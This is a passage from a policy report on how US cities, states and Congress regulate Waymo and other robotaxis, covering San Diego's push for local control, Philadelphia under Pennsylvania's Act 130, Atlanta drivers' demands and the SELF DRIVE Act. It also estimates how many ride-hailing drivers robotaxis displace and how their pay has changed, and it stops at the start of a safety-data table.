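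Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026) reported that the council then voted unanimously to ask the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate. According to KOGO News' *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?* (2026), the resolution also called for protections for workers who might lose their livelihoods to AI and self-driving vehicles, and supported the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act in Congress. That act appears to be the Mullin bill that Lurie had endorsed.

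Some headlines made the vote sound stronger than it was. *San Diego City Council passes resolution to regulate Waymo and autonomous vehicles* (Giraudet, 2026) explains that the council was requesting local control and could not regulate Waymo unless the state agreed. The vote did not delay the service, which opened fully a month later. Opposition may also have been weaker than the unanimous vote suggests, because the measure had no legal force and council members could side with drivers without taking the service away from anyone who liked it.

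### The freeway restriction of November 2026

California took a much more forceful step two months later, on 11 November, when the DMV barred Waymo from carrying passengers in driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymos had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On Highway 280, another tried to pass police officers who were slowing the traffic behind them. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction zone and that its cars hit nothing there.

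The DMV said Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other cities too. The California halt was the company's second in the state that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Before it can return to the state's freeways, Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. Until then, it can test them there with a specialist in the car.

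This was better oversight than Cruise got in 2023. The DMV had an option between accepting a voluntary promise and ordering a complete shutdown. It restricted service on the type of road where the trouble had occurred, before anyone was hurt there, and left the rest running. Waymo's decision to stop elsewhere also suggests that one state's regulator can protect passengers in other states.

The restriction does little to address the cities' complaints, most of which concern ordinary streets. A week after it took effect, San Diego's transport officials renewed their call for local control. Murga (2026), in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, linked the call to the freeway order and to a driverless-car incident at a trolley station in the city. MTS had warned the commission about its trolleys nine months earlier, and the staff had told MTS to raise such policy questions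 in a separate rulemaking on self-driving cars. If the commission ever reconsiders its refusal to give cities a veto, it will probably do so in that rulemaking.

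## Philadelphia, Atlanta and Congress: moving the decision away from cities

A 2022 Pennsylvania law legalised driverless service and barred cities from regulating it. Philadelphia is entitled only to ten days' notice, whereas California's cities can file a protest when Waymo applies to expand. Georgia law gives Atlanta little more say than Philadelphia has, and a bill in Congress would similarly limit the states.

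### Pennsylvania's Act 130

Pennsylvania's Act 130 took effect in July 2023. It allows cars at Levels 3, 4 and 5 to operate commercially, with or without a human driver, and makes the state transport department, PennDOT, their only regulator. PennDOT's *Automated Vehicles* web page says the ban on local rules is meant to ensure uniformity across the state.

The ban covers "all ordinances, policies and rules of a local authority" about self-driving cars, according to the text in Justia's *2023 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes* (2023). A city keeps its ordinary powers, such as those over parking and street closures, provided it does not single out self-driving cars. For example, Philadelphia can close a street to all traffic, including Waymo's cars, for a parade, but it can't close the street only to robotaxis.

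A company gets permission mainly by vouching for itself:

1. It sends PennDOT a form with its contact details, insurance and safety management plan, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2022) explained when the act passed. It also agrees to obey traffic law and to let Pennsylvania's courts hear cases about its crashes, according to FindLaw's *Pennsylvania Statutes Title 75 Pa.C.S.A. Vehicles § 8506. Self-certification*.
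2. PennDOT has 30 days to reject the form. It can do so only if the form is incomplete, does not certify that the car meets the legal requirements, or contains a serious inaccuracy that the company won't clear up. Otherwise PennDOT must issue a certificate, which never needs renewing, under FindLaw's *Pennsylvania Statutes Title 75 Pa.C.S.A. Vehicles § 8507*.
3. The company tells the local government at least ten days before it starts.
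4. For paid rides in Philadelphia, the cars can work for any ride-hailing company licensed by the Philadelphia Parking Authority. The authority can't use its licence to demand a human driver, extra testing or special standards for the software, according to the section on commercial operation reproduced by FindLaw.

A poor safety record in another state is not among the reasons for rejecting a form.

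PennDOT has more power once the cars are on the road. Its secretary can ban them from any highway where they would be a hazard, according to the statute on Counsel Stack, and could use this power to impose something like California's freeway restriction. PennDOT's *Highly Automated Vehicle Accident Reporting Guidelines* (2024) gives companies six hours to report a crash that injures someone or damages property, half the time D.C.'s November bill would have allowed. But under *75 Pa. C.S. § 8510.1*, the department can suspend or limit a certificate only if the car doesn't meet the act's requirements or the company gave materially false information on its form.

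These rules have not led to a quick launch. Waymo began testing in Philadelphia in July 2025, and fifteen months later it still had a person behind the wheel and would not say when that would change, according to PhillyVoice's *After testing in Philly for more than a year, Waymo won't offer* (2026). PennDOT's *Current Certificate Holders* listed seven companies and institutions, including Waymo, all with certificates for cars with a driver on board. WPXI's *Waymo’s autonomous vehicles now making their way around Pittsburgh* (2026) reported that Waymo said in September it did not yet have state permission to remove the driver in Pittsburgh but hoped to start commercial service there soon.

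Since PennDOT's review can last only 30 days, the wait is probably due more to Waymo's preparations than to the state. In San Diego, Waymo needed approval from two state agencies and still took its first riders within a year of announcing its plans. Pennsylvania's law makes it hard for opponents to stop a launch, but Waymo still decides when it is ready.

### The hearing of 12 May 2026

The labour and transportation committees of Philadelphia's city council held a joint hearing on Waymo in May. About 100 people rallied outside City Hall beforehand, according to WHYY's *Philadelphia officials question city’s lack of power over driverless cars* (2026). Council members, unions, religious leaders and drivers demanded that PennDOT halt Waymo's progress until it had answered their concerns.

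Anna Kelly, a senior policy adviser in Philadelphia's transport office, told the committees that state law left the city "entirely preempted in regulating this technology". Council members asked whether the city could instead negotiate an agreement in which Waymo promised local investment. Kelly said the city didn't have the leverage to ask, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Activists and City Council want Waymo stopped in Philadelphia*.

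Waymo sent written testimony but no witnesses to the Philadelphia City Council hearing. PhillyVoice's *Waymo is a no-show at City Council hearing* (2026) quotes Waymo spokesman Ethan Teicher as saying that "relitigating this decision in the City Council ignores the law". The company had sent its regional policy chief to Boston's hearings, although Boston's council could not legalise its service either. Pennsylvania's legislators had already given Waymo what it wanted, but Massachusetts legislators had not yet decided the question and might have been influenced by what happened in Boston.

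Waymo's absence from the hearing was still a mistake if it wanted to be a welcome neighbour, as its written statement claimed. Matthew Stanley, an engineering professor at Drexel University, testified that he didn't think hacking the cars would take serious skill, but acknowledged that Waymo might have protections he didn't know about. Nobody from the company was there to describe any. Council members also asked Kelly about tickets, video recordings and remote operators, but Kelly could not answer for Waymo. Jim Harrity, who chaired the hearing, said, "These things are driving on our streets and we have no say."

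Drivers in Philadelphia, which has about 60,000 gig workers, worried about losing their income. Stephan Hernandez, a 21-year-old Uber driver and member of 32BJ SEIU, objected to giving the city's money "to a robot that can't even spend it here". The Transport Workers Union, which represents transit workers in Philadelphia and New York, had opposed Waymo's tests from the start, according to WHYY's *Self-driving car company Waymo officially expands to Philadelphia*.

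Speakers at the rally attacked Uber's food-delivery robots, which already used Philadelphia's pavements, as well as Waymo's robotaxis. That makes a temporary alliance like the one Uber and unions formed in D.C. less likely here. The unions also had less to offer Uber, because the city council had no power to pass a human-share rule.

### A tax on robots

On 29 October, Harrity tried another approach and proposed a tax on machines that do work in place of people. Providers would pay 5% of the fare or $1, whichever is greater, for each robotaxi ride, and the minimum for a robot delivery would be 50 cents. The rate for driverless freight would be 3%, based on the miles driven in the city, according to PhillyVoice's *Philly considers new tax on Uber Eats robots and Waymo driverless taxis* (2026).

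Harrity argues that the city loses wage and business taxes when a machine replaces a worker. Revenue from the proposed tax would pay for free transit passes for people on low incomes. "A company that keeps hiring humans never owes a dollar," he said, according to WHYY's *Philly council member proposes tax on driverless vehicles, delivery robots* (2026).

The $1 minimum would be 10% of a $10 fare, and the 5% rate would apply only to fares above $20. If Waymo ran 200 cars in Philadelphia at its national average of about 125 rides per car per week, it would give 1.3 million rides a year and owe at least $1.3 million. D.C.'s November bill would have charged a fleet of that size less, roughly $821,000 a year, based on its mileage. Unlike a tax on rides, D.C.'s charge would have given companies a slight incentive to reduce empty miles.

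Act 130 may well override the tax. Harrity designed the tax to apply only when a machine replaces a person, so it singles out the vehicles that the act protects from local rules. A court might have to decide. The city could argue that a tax on revenue doesn't regulate how a car operates, and Waymo could answer that the act overrides all local ordinances relating to self-driving cars, without an exception for taxes.

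A tax on every ride-hailing trip, with or without a human driver, would be less open to challenge. Earlier in 2026, Mayor Cherelle Parker proposed taxing Uber to raise money for schools, but the council rejected the idea in June, according to PhillyVoice's *City Council cuts Mayor Parker's proposed taxes on Uber, Airbnb* (2026). Human drivers might have paid part of that tax through lower earnings, a problem that a tax on robotaxis alone would avoid.

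Uber could owe Harrity's tax before Waymo does, because Uber's delivery robots are already operating and Waymo's passenger service has not begun. The tax would apply to apps that sell an automated service as well as to the companies that own the machines.

### Atlanta's drivers and the airport

Since 2017, Georgia has allowed registered and insured cars to drive with nobody inside if they can obey traffic law and stop safely when their systems fail. Atlanta's drivers therefore have to ask for new restrictions on an existing service.

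That service has grown quickly. Waymo's cars arrived on Uber's app in June 2025 and had driven more than 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a human driver by the end of March 2026, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis*. If nearly all of those miles came after the launch, the cars together averaged a little under 20,000 miles a day. At 150 miles a day per car, that would take about 130 cars, and probably more by the end of the period.

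In July 2026, drivers held a rally against Waymo's expansion and circulated a petition for regulation, as 95.5 WSB's *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta* (2026) reported. The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union, a group of independent contractors, has asked officials for four things:

- a ban on robotaxi pick-ups at Hartsfield-Jackson airport
- a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride, to retrain and support displaced drivers
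- a cap on the number of robotaxis
- more data from the companies

Axios notes that some of this would need state action. The fleet cap almost certainly would, because it would restrict cars that Georgia already allows.

Uber's trip records might help the union most, because they could show how much of the drivers' reported loss of income is due to Waymo. In *Uber drivers in Atlanta report earnings slashed in half* (Dukes, 2026), some drivers said they had lost much of their income since Waymo arrived. The union's evidence consists of anecdotes and screenshots from a WhatsApp group, and Liza Ramsey, who presented its demands to the city council, acknowledged that petrol and insurance costs could also be responsible.

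The airport is more promising because the city owns it. Atlanta's council already votes on how to run the kerb there, and in November it held back a $27.5 million kerbside management contract after a debate about procurement errors (Toone, 2026, *Atlanta City Council debates procurement process over airport curbside management*). The dispute wasn't about robotaxis, but it shows that council members can delay airport business they don't like. San Antonio used the same kind of control to reach an agreement with Waymo, and San Diego's transit board wanted to use it for a ban.

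Airport trips matter to drivers because they are reliable work. A ban on robotaxi pick-ups there would preserve that work without affecting Waymo's service in the rest of the city, but robotaxis that dropped passengers off at the terminal would have to leave empty.

For now the ban would hardly hurt Uber. Riders in Atlanta book Waymo's cars through Uber, so someone who landed at Hartsfield-Jackson could open the same app and get a human driver. From 2028, when Waymo moves to its own app, its customers would have to use a competitor to get home from the airport. The ban, which is the drivers' most practical demand, would then give Uber some of the advantage it wants from a human-share rule. Uber says it supports a managed mix of drivers and robotaxis and a transition plan for displaced workers, so it could probably accept the drivers' proposal.

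An airport ban would be riskier in Philadelphia, even though that city also owns its airport. Act 130 overrides local "policies" as well as ordinances, and Waymo could argue that this includes an airport policy against robotaxis. The city could reply that it was acting as a landlord, not a regulator.

### The SELF DRIVE Act

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the SELF DRIVE Act on 5 February 2026 (U.S. Congress, *H.R. 7390*, 2026). Smart Cities Dive reported that a House committee had discussed a draft he wrote with Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, on 13 January.

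Under the bill, a manufacturer would certify its own safety case for an automated driving system and submit it to NHTSA. States and cities could then no longer prohibit the company, "in whole or in part", from making the system, selling it or introducing it into interstate commerce, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Pennsylvania also lets companies certify themselves and prevents local governments from refusing them.

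But the bill may not go as far as Act 130. The clause Sidley quotes covers making and selling the cars but doesn't mention running a taxi service with them. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, states would keep their authority over traffic, registration, inspection and insurance, and people could still sue manufacturers after a crash.

New York could therefore argue that its law requiring a hand on the wheel is an ordinary traffic rule. A manufacturer could answer that nobody will buy a robotaxi that can't legally drive, so the law prohibits sales at least "in part". The courts would have to decide whether Congress had allowed robotaxis in New York.

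New Jersey's proposed sensor requirement looks more vulnerable, because it concerns how a company builds its driving system. Tesla would benefit if the requirement were blocked. Uber's human-share rule might survive, since it limits the rides an app can offer, not the cars a manufacturer can sell. The bill would also block some state requirements for manufacturers to report crash data, according to PolicyRisk. States would then depend more on NHTSA for evidence about cars on their roads.

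A House subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a page on the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, lists 11 cosponsors, all Republicans. Dingell is not among them, so the bill seems to have lost the Democratic support its draft had.

Its supporters could try to attach it to a larger bill that Congress has to pass. The highway bill, due by 30 September, was an obvious candidate, but in July Ogozalek (2026) reported in *Graves* that the bill would not reach the House floor until after the August recess. By early December Congress had still passed no law on self-driving cars. Any bill that this Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

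The Senate is divided too. At a hearing on 4 February, Waymo and Tesla called for national rules. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has argued that national standards could reduce fragmentation among state requirements. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, supports a law written for self-driving cars but doubts that the proposed preemption would leave states enough authority to respond to safety problems, according to eWeek.

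The Trump administration is working on requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Congress could replace state rules with federal ones if NHTSA finishes these requirements first. If Congress acts before then, it would replace some state rules with documents that manufacturers have certified themselves.

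### Who is lobbying Washington, and for what

Waymo spent more than $1 million on federal lobbying between April and June 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026). Uber spent a similar amount, while Zoox and Tesla spent far less. Waymo reported spending about as much over six months on its campaign in New York State.

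Waymo and Uber reported similar lobbying totals, but Uber may have spent considerably less on robotaxis. Robotaxis are Waymo's main business, while Uber also lobbies about drivers' employment status, insurance and food delivery. Federal filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but don't divide the money between them. Union spending is even harder to compare, because the Teamsters and the Transport Workers Union lobby on many subjects unrelated to self-driving cars.

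In Congress, as in the states, Waymo wants a faster route to driverless service on its own app, and Uber wants a gradual rollout alongside human drivers. Each could accept national rules if they suited its approach.

The unions have asked for a halt in Philadelphia, a person in every car in Massachusetts, and caps and a fee in Atlanta. Broad federal preemption would threaten all of these. The unions' biggest successes have come from blocking changes to state or D.C. law, and a federal law that allowed driverless service everywhere would undo them. Such a law could also give Waymo what it has failed to win in Albany and Boston.

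### Testing the case for uniform rules

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in its *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) that a national law would prevent a patchwork of state rules and make the Department of Transportation finish its own safety standards. Briceno (2026) reports in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* that Latta also presents the bill as a safety measure that would fill gaps in federal law.

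The patchwork of state rules has not stopped Waymo so far. The cities that Compton counted in September are in seven states, each with its own rules, and Waymo has complied with all of them. New York and Massachusetts keep it out because their laws don't allow driverless service, not because their paperwork is different. By asking Congress for uniform rules, the industry is also asking for permission that some states have refused.

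The argument is much stronger within a state. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, lists 16 municipalities around Pittsburgh on its Pennsylvania certificate. If each could require its own permit, one refusal might block a route that the other 15 had approved. It is also true that few suburbs have the staff to evaluate driving software.

Some metropolitan areas also cross state lines. Central Philadelphia is one bridge away from New Jersey, where the pending bill would impose its own testing rules. Washington has the same problem with Maryland and Virginia. National rules would help passengers in these places more than in Atlanta, but agreements between neighbouring states could also help.

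### Testing the case for local control

The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, opposes what its witness Brooks (2026) called a "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority". Cities argue, more practically, that their own police, firefighters and teachers have to deal with the cars.

Philadelphia's experience supports them. Kelly told the May hearing that the city was worried about how Waymo's cars would behave around ambulances. A working group to plan training with emergency services was due to meet for the first time later that month, ten months after Waymo began testing. The cars had people at the wheel, so the delay may have done no harm. But a city that could grant or refuse permits could have required the training before the first car arrived. In Austin, because the school district had its own buses, it noticed that Waymo's cars were passing them while they were stopped,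 and it asked the company to pause during drop-offs and pick-ups.

Cities would probably use their power for more than training and school buses. Philadelphia's council members wanted Waymo stopped, and they raised safety concerns mixed with fears about jobs. Boston's safety-operator rule would have made a commercial service pointless. A state that wants robotaxis has good reason to expect that a local veto would become a ban.

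That is a reason to keep cities from deciding whether robotaxis may operate, but not to take away their say over emergency access, loading zones and data. Pennsylvania could leave PennDOT in charge of certificates and still let Philadelphia require companies to staff a phone line, or close streets near a fire to robotaxis. Pittsburgh's rules might be slightly different, but a company that can map both cities in detail could handle that.

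The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in July with San Francisco's support, takes roughly this approach nationally. It would set standard procedures for robotaxis that meet emergency crews at fires, crashes and road closures (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reported that supporters want national standards to keep the cars from impeding emergency work. Philadelphia might gain more from such a law than San Francisco, since California already has an emergency-line rule and Philadelphia cannot write one.

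## What is known about drivers' jobs and pay

The best-known estimate of how many drivers robotaxis will displace comes from Uber. Javi Correoso, its policy chief, argued at a D.C. Council hearing in July 2026 that using only driverless cars displaces roughly four drivers per vehicle, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Uber Is Lobbying to Put Human Drivers in D.C. Waymos*. If that held everywhere, Waymo's 4,000 cars would already have displaced about 16,000 drivers, and the 20,000 cars it plans to have by the end of 2027 would displace about 80,000.

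### Where the figure of four drivers comes from

The figure appears in the white paper that Uber published two months before the hearing. The company writes that "one AV does the work of about four drivers" in California because most drivers work part-time and a robotaxi is online for most of the day. It does not show the calculation. The closest it comes is to report that 61% of its drivers and couriers use the app for fewer than 20 hours a week and 85% for fewer than 40, but those figures are global and include food couriers.

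The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. A robotaxi in service for 16 hours a day works 112 hours a week. If the average driver works 28 hours, then

112 ÷ 28 = 4.

The ratio is high mainly because drivers work short hours. Four people driving 28 hours a week do the work of 2.8 people driving 40. In New York, where most for-hire drivers work at least 32 hours and have no other income, a robotaxi would displace fewer people but harm each of them more.

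Hours in service are also a crude measure, since a robotaxi can spend many of them empty, so it is better to compare rides. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles at the start of that month. That makes about 170 rides per car per week, or somewhat fewer if the fleets were larger than those minimums. A driver who gives 1.5 rides an hour for 28 hours a week gives 42 rides, so one robotaxi would match four such drivers, or three if they gave two rides an hour. Uber's figure is therefore plausible for California, but at Waymo's national average of 125 rides per car per week, one robotaxi would match three drivers at the lower rate and about two at the higher.

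A robotaxi does the work of more drivers than it displaces, because some of its passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home. If half of its rides would not otherwise have been taken by car service, it takes only 56 hours of work a week from human drivers, and the ratio falls from four drivers per robotaxi to two.

Nobody has measured that share well. YipitData (2026), which sells spending data to investors, examined emailed receipts from established Uber riders in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The 268 who had started using Waymo's own app averaged 25.3 rides across Uber, Lyft and Waymo in the first half of 2026, up from 22.8 a year earlier. Their Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate as those of 9,493 riders who had never used Waymo.

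Waymo appears to have taken few rides from Uber's drivers, but the sample is small and consists of unusually heavy users. People who suddenly need more rides are also more likely to try a second app, so these users' Uber trips might have grown without Waymo.

YipitData also estimated that robotaxis took 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, according to *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026), published on the Russian site iXBT. These shares put a rough upper limit on drivers' losses so far. If none of the robotaxi rides were new, human drivers in the two Californian cities have lost 15% of the business they would have had, or about 8% if half the rides were new.

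A robotaxi does the same number of rides whichever app sends the passenger, so each Uber robotaxi would displace as many drivers as each Waymo robotaxi. Correoso used the ratio to argue against apps with only driverless cars. But Uber's case for hybrid networks depends on cities needing fewer robotaxis under them, and the ratio is not evidence of that.

### Pay in five robotaxi cities

Most of the public evidence on pay comes from one company, Gridwise, whose app helps drivers track their earnings. Gridwise pays for its own studies and sells both the app and analysis of the data. The data cover more than 800 million trips, but drivers who track their earnings probably drive more than average.

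Gridwise's *How Are Robotaxis Affecting Driver Pay in AV Cities?* (2025) compared median results in four cities with the national trend. The table shows the changes from July 2024 to July 2025.

| Place | Pay per trip | Trips per hour | Pay per hour | Pay per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −3.1% | −5.1% | −6.9% | +7.8% |
| Los Angeles | +0.4% | −9.9% | −4.7% | −18.4% |
| Phoenix | −2.4% | +0.9% | −3.8% | −9.0% |
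| Austin | −5.3% | +1.3% | −5.3% | −7.0% |
| Nationwide | +3.4% | −2.7% | +1.0% | +8.0% |

Hourly pay fell in all four cities while it rose nationally. In Phoenix and Austin, drivers gave slightly more trips per hour than before, though they should have waited longer between trips if robotaxis were taking their riders. Something else was reducing their pay per trip, perhaps shorter trips. Waymo had also run a commercial service in Phoenix since 2020, so a comparison that begins in 2024 misses most of any effect its arrival had.

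Los Angeles is the strongest case. Waymo opened there in November 2024, in the middle of the period, and trips per hour then fell sharply. Protests the following summer may explain part of the fall, since Hubbard notes that they also depressed Waymo's ridership. But the decline outlasted the protests. In January, Gridwise Analytics (2026), using data to the end of 2025, reported that trips per hour in Los Angeles were still nearly 10% lower than a year earlier. In October, Tidmarsh (2026) reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* that Gridwise had again found the city's drivers working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived.

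Los Angeles also has a depressed film industry. Film workers short of money may take fewer rides or start driving for Uber themselves, and either would leave existing drivers with fewer trips. Only a small minority of Los Angeles County residents used services like Waymo, mostly younger and more educated people, according to a spring 2026 survey of 1,280 residents by USC Schaeffer, a research centre at the University of Southern California.

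The January study added Atlanta. Across the five cities, trips per hour fell by 5.3%, compared with 2.6% nationally. For a driver who used to give 60 rides a week, that difference amounts to one to two rides a week. Hourly pay fell by 3.7% in Los Angeles and 1.7% in San Francisco in the last quarter of 2025, according to Star-Telegram's *Labor sounds the alarm on Washington, D.C., driverless car bill* (2026). It fell in Phoenix too, but not in Austin or Atlanta.

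In Austin and Atlanta, where pay has been steadier, riders book Waymo's cars through Uber's app. Uber's white paper contrasts "consistent" earnings in hybrid cities with falling hourly earnings in San Francisco and Los Angeles. But Austin and Atlanta also got robotaxis last and have the fewest, and their small fleets would explain the steadier pay at least as well as the shared app does. Bloomberg estimated that Austin had just over 300 of Waymo's cars in September 2026 and Atlanta just over 200, against more than 500 in Phoenix. Uber also lists Phoenix among its successes, although Gridwise found hourly pay falling there.

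### Who disappears from the averages

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has said that drivers in Austin and Atlanta are "making more money". He has also said that Uber is recruiting fewer drivers in both cities, partly to protect current drivers' earnings, Axios reported. Both statements can be true, because displacement may not show up in pay data. App drivers rarely get laid off, but some stop because they find the work no longer worth it, and others never start.

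If three drivers earn $300, $600 and $900 a week, and the lowest earner quits because robotaxis have taken too many rides, average pay among working drivers rises from $600 to $750 even if neither remaining driver gets a raise. To measure the harm to drivers properly, a study would have to follow the same drivers over time, including those who quit, and compare cities that got robotaxis early with similar cities that got them later. Uber has the records to do this, and says in the white paper that it plans to support independent research on individual cities.

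San Francisco may be an example of this effect. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* found that the quarterly earnings of the city's drivers rose 16% over the two years to the second quarter of 2026. That may be because drivers worked longer hours or because less committed drivers left. But Gridwise also found that the platform's fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 while the median price of a ride stayed at $16.95.

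A plausible explanation is that competition with Waymo stopped Uber and Lyft from raising prices, and that they gave up part of their own share of fares to keep drivers. A California law that reduced the insurance Uber must carry may also have cut its costs, but that law applies in Los Angeles too, where the platforms' fee rate fell by only 3.3%. The rate fell in all five robotaxi cities and rose in the rest of the country. Gridwise warns that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other causes. If robotaxis are the cause, Uber has been absorbing some of the loss that it tells legislators falls on drivers.

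Drivers' own accounts are much worse than the medians. Some in Austin have reported losing 30% to 40% of their income, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, and some in Atlanta about half. These accounts may well be accurate, since a driver who relied on short evening trips downtown, where robotaxis are most concentrated, could lose far more than one who works the airport. But the drivers who speak to reporters are not a random sample, and the evidence for these larger losses is anecdotal in both cities.

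The losses measured so far are modest and largest in Los Angeles, and they were measured when robotaxi rides still cost more than Uber's. Gridwise cites a projection by S&P Global that robotaxis will have to charge about $1 a mile to be profitable at scale, while human-driven rides cost about $3.25. If fares fall close to $1 a mile, pay data from 2025 will be a poor guide to the effect on drivers.

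### The jobs robotaxis create

Robotaxis need people to clean, charge and repair them, to retrieve stalled cars and to answer passengers. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Leah Kaplan and colleagues at George Washington University estimated how many. They observed commercial services, read company and regulatory documents and interviewed 27 experts. In their models, replacing a traditional taxi service with robotaxis cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%.

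Wages among the remaining jobs were higher on average. That doesn't help drivers who don't get one of these jobs, which may need different skills or be in another part of town.

Waymo has made a more concrete promise in Washington. Axios reported that Matthew Walsh, its regional policy chief, acknowledged to the D.C. Council that drivers would lose work, but said the company would hire hundreds of people at two service centres in the city. He also expected more demand for suppliers, such as those that sell tyres. Suppose Waymo hired 200 people full-time to look after 200 cars, the most the bill would have allowed at first. Each car would then provide 40 hours of depot work a week in place of 112 hours of driving, a fall of 64%, in the middle of Kaplan's range.

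Remote operator jobs are unlikely to make up for the lost driving jobs. Waymo's California fleet requested help about 73 times an hour in the third quarter. If each request took three minutes, fewer than four operators would be busy on average, and about 15 full-time workers could cover the whole week. Waymo needs many more for busy hours and emergencies, as the San Francisco blackout showed. But even 150 operators would be one for every 14 cars, and California lets companies put these jobs overseas.

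Much less is known about pay. Tesla's advertised rate of $25 to $30 an hour in New York is for safety operators, whose jobs end once the car can drive alone. Axios' account of Waymo's promise includes no wage figures. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) describes former Lyft drivers who now clean and service robotaxis. A depot job may offer steadier pay than driving, but its fixed shifts rule it out for many people who chose Uber because they could work around children or another job.

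### What each remedy would do for a driver

The proposed remedies are far apart, as the example of a 200-robotaxi fleet shows. At 112 hours a week each, the cars would do about 1.16 million hours of driving a year. If drivers gross $20 an hour, that work is worth $23 million. If half the rides are new, drivers would lose about $12 million of it, and if they could earn three-quarters as much in other work, their net loss would be about $3 million a year.

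Delaying the launch by a year would spare drivers that loss at no cost to the public budget, although riders would go without the service. This helps explain why unions prefer delay to compensation. D.C.'s November bill would have raised at most $247,000 for retraining from a fleet of that size in its first year, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate of the loss. The fleet would displace 800 drivers by Uber's ratio, so the retraining money would come to about $309 each.

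A slow launch can reduce the number of drivers forced out, not just delay their departure, because drivers quit all the time. Suppose 2,000 of a city's 10,000 drivers quit each year for their own reasons. If each robotaxi displaces four drivers, companies could add 500 robotaxis a year without forcing anyone out, provided the apps did not replace the drivers who quit. They could add 1,000 if each robotaxi displaced only two. Regulators could set a fleet cap this way if they knew the quit rate and how many drivers each robotaxi displaces, but none of the caps proposed so far seems to be based on such a calculation.

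Khosrowshahi has also said that robotaxis should spread in a "slower" and "more deliberate" way than AI has, according to *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* (Yildirim, 2026). At the time, Uber offered robotaxis in seven cities and was aiming for as many as 15 by the end of the year. S&P expects robotaxis to provide about 10% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, Quartz reported. If that growth were spread evenly across the country, most of the displacement might happen through drivers choosing to leave, but it won't in the few cities where Waymo's cars are concentrated.

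Retraining funds are small, and it is also hard to decide who qualifies for them. When a factory closes, its records show who lost a job, but there is no list of drivers whose app sent them fewer rides. Dividing D.C.'s $247,000 among all 35,000 gig workers would give each about $7. A better rule would use the apps' records to find people who drove regularly before robotaxis arrived and whose hours or pay then fell. There would also need to be jobs to train them for, and Uber itself doubts that robotaxi depots will provide enough.

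Atlanta's drivers want a fee of 50 cents to $1 a ride, which would raise more than D.C.'s fund. It would bring in $650,000 to $1.3 million a year from 200 cars. By Uber's ratio, that is roughly $800 to $1,600 for each displaced driver, which could pay for a short course or a few weeks' rent.

A charge per mile comes to a similar amount. Waymo's average ride in California is 4.25 miles, but its cars drive about 8.2 miles per ride because nearly half of their miles are without a passenger. D.C.'s two proposed rates would have come to $1.22 or 61 cents a ride. On a fare of around $17, neither is likely to send many passengers back to human drivers, so the charge would help drivers mainly through how the city spent the money. If the charge also covered human-driven cars, as the Institute for Progress wanted, drivers could end up helping to pay for their own retraining.

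Bargaining rights could be worth more to those who keep driving. Gridwise puts the median platform fee outside the robotaxi cities at $3.54 a trip, $1.90 more than in San Francisco. If a union in Massachusetts won that difference for its members, a driver giving 56 rides a week would gain about $106 a week. California has also given Uber and Lyft drivers collective bargaining rights, according to KQED's *Waymo, Uber, Lyft to Expand on SF’s Market Street*, but the platforms in San Francisco have already given up much of the money a union there might have asked for.

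Better pay per trip also attracts more drivers, who share the same number of rides, and each robotaxi leaves fewer rides to share. To protect its members' weekly income, a union would have to negotiate over recruitment as well as pay. Uber has already chosen to recruit less in Austin and Atlanta, but it can reverse that at any time. A contract could require it to limit recruitment as its robotaxi fleet grew, though this would not prevent the loss of rides to Waymo's own app.

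## What is known about safety, and what permits add

Keeping robotaxis out of a city protects drivers' incomes, but if robotaxis are safer than human drivers, it also leads to more injuries on the roads. The evidence that they are safer is strong for Waymo on ordinary streets in cities with little snow, but much weaker for other companies and conditions.

### Waymo's figures and how it gets them

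By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes data that compares them with human drivers in those places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
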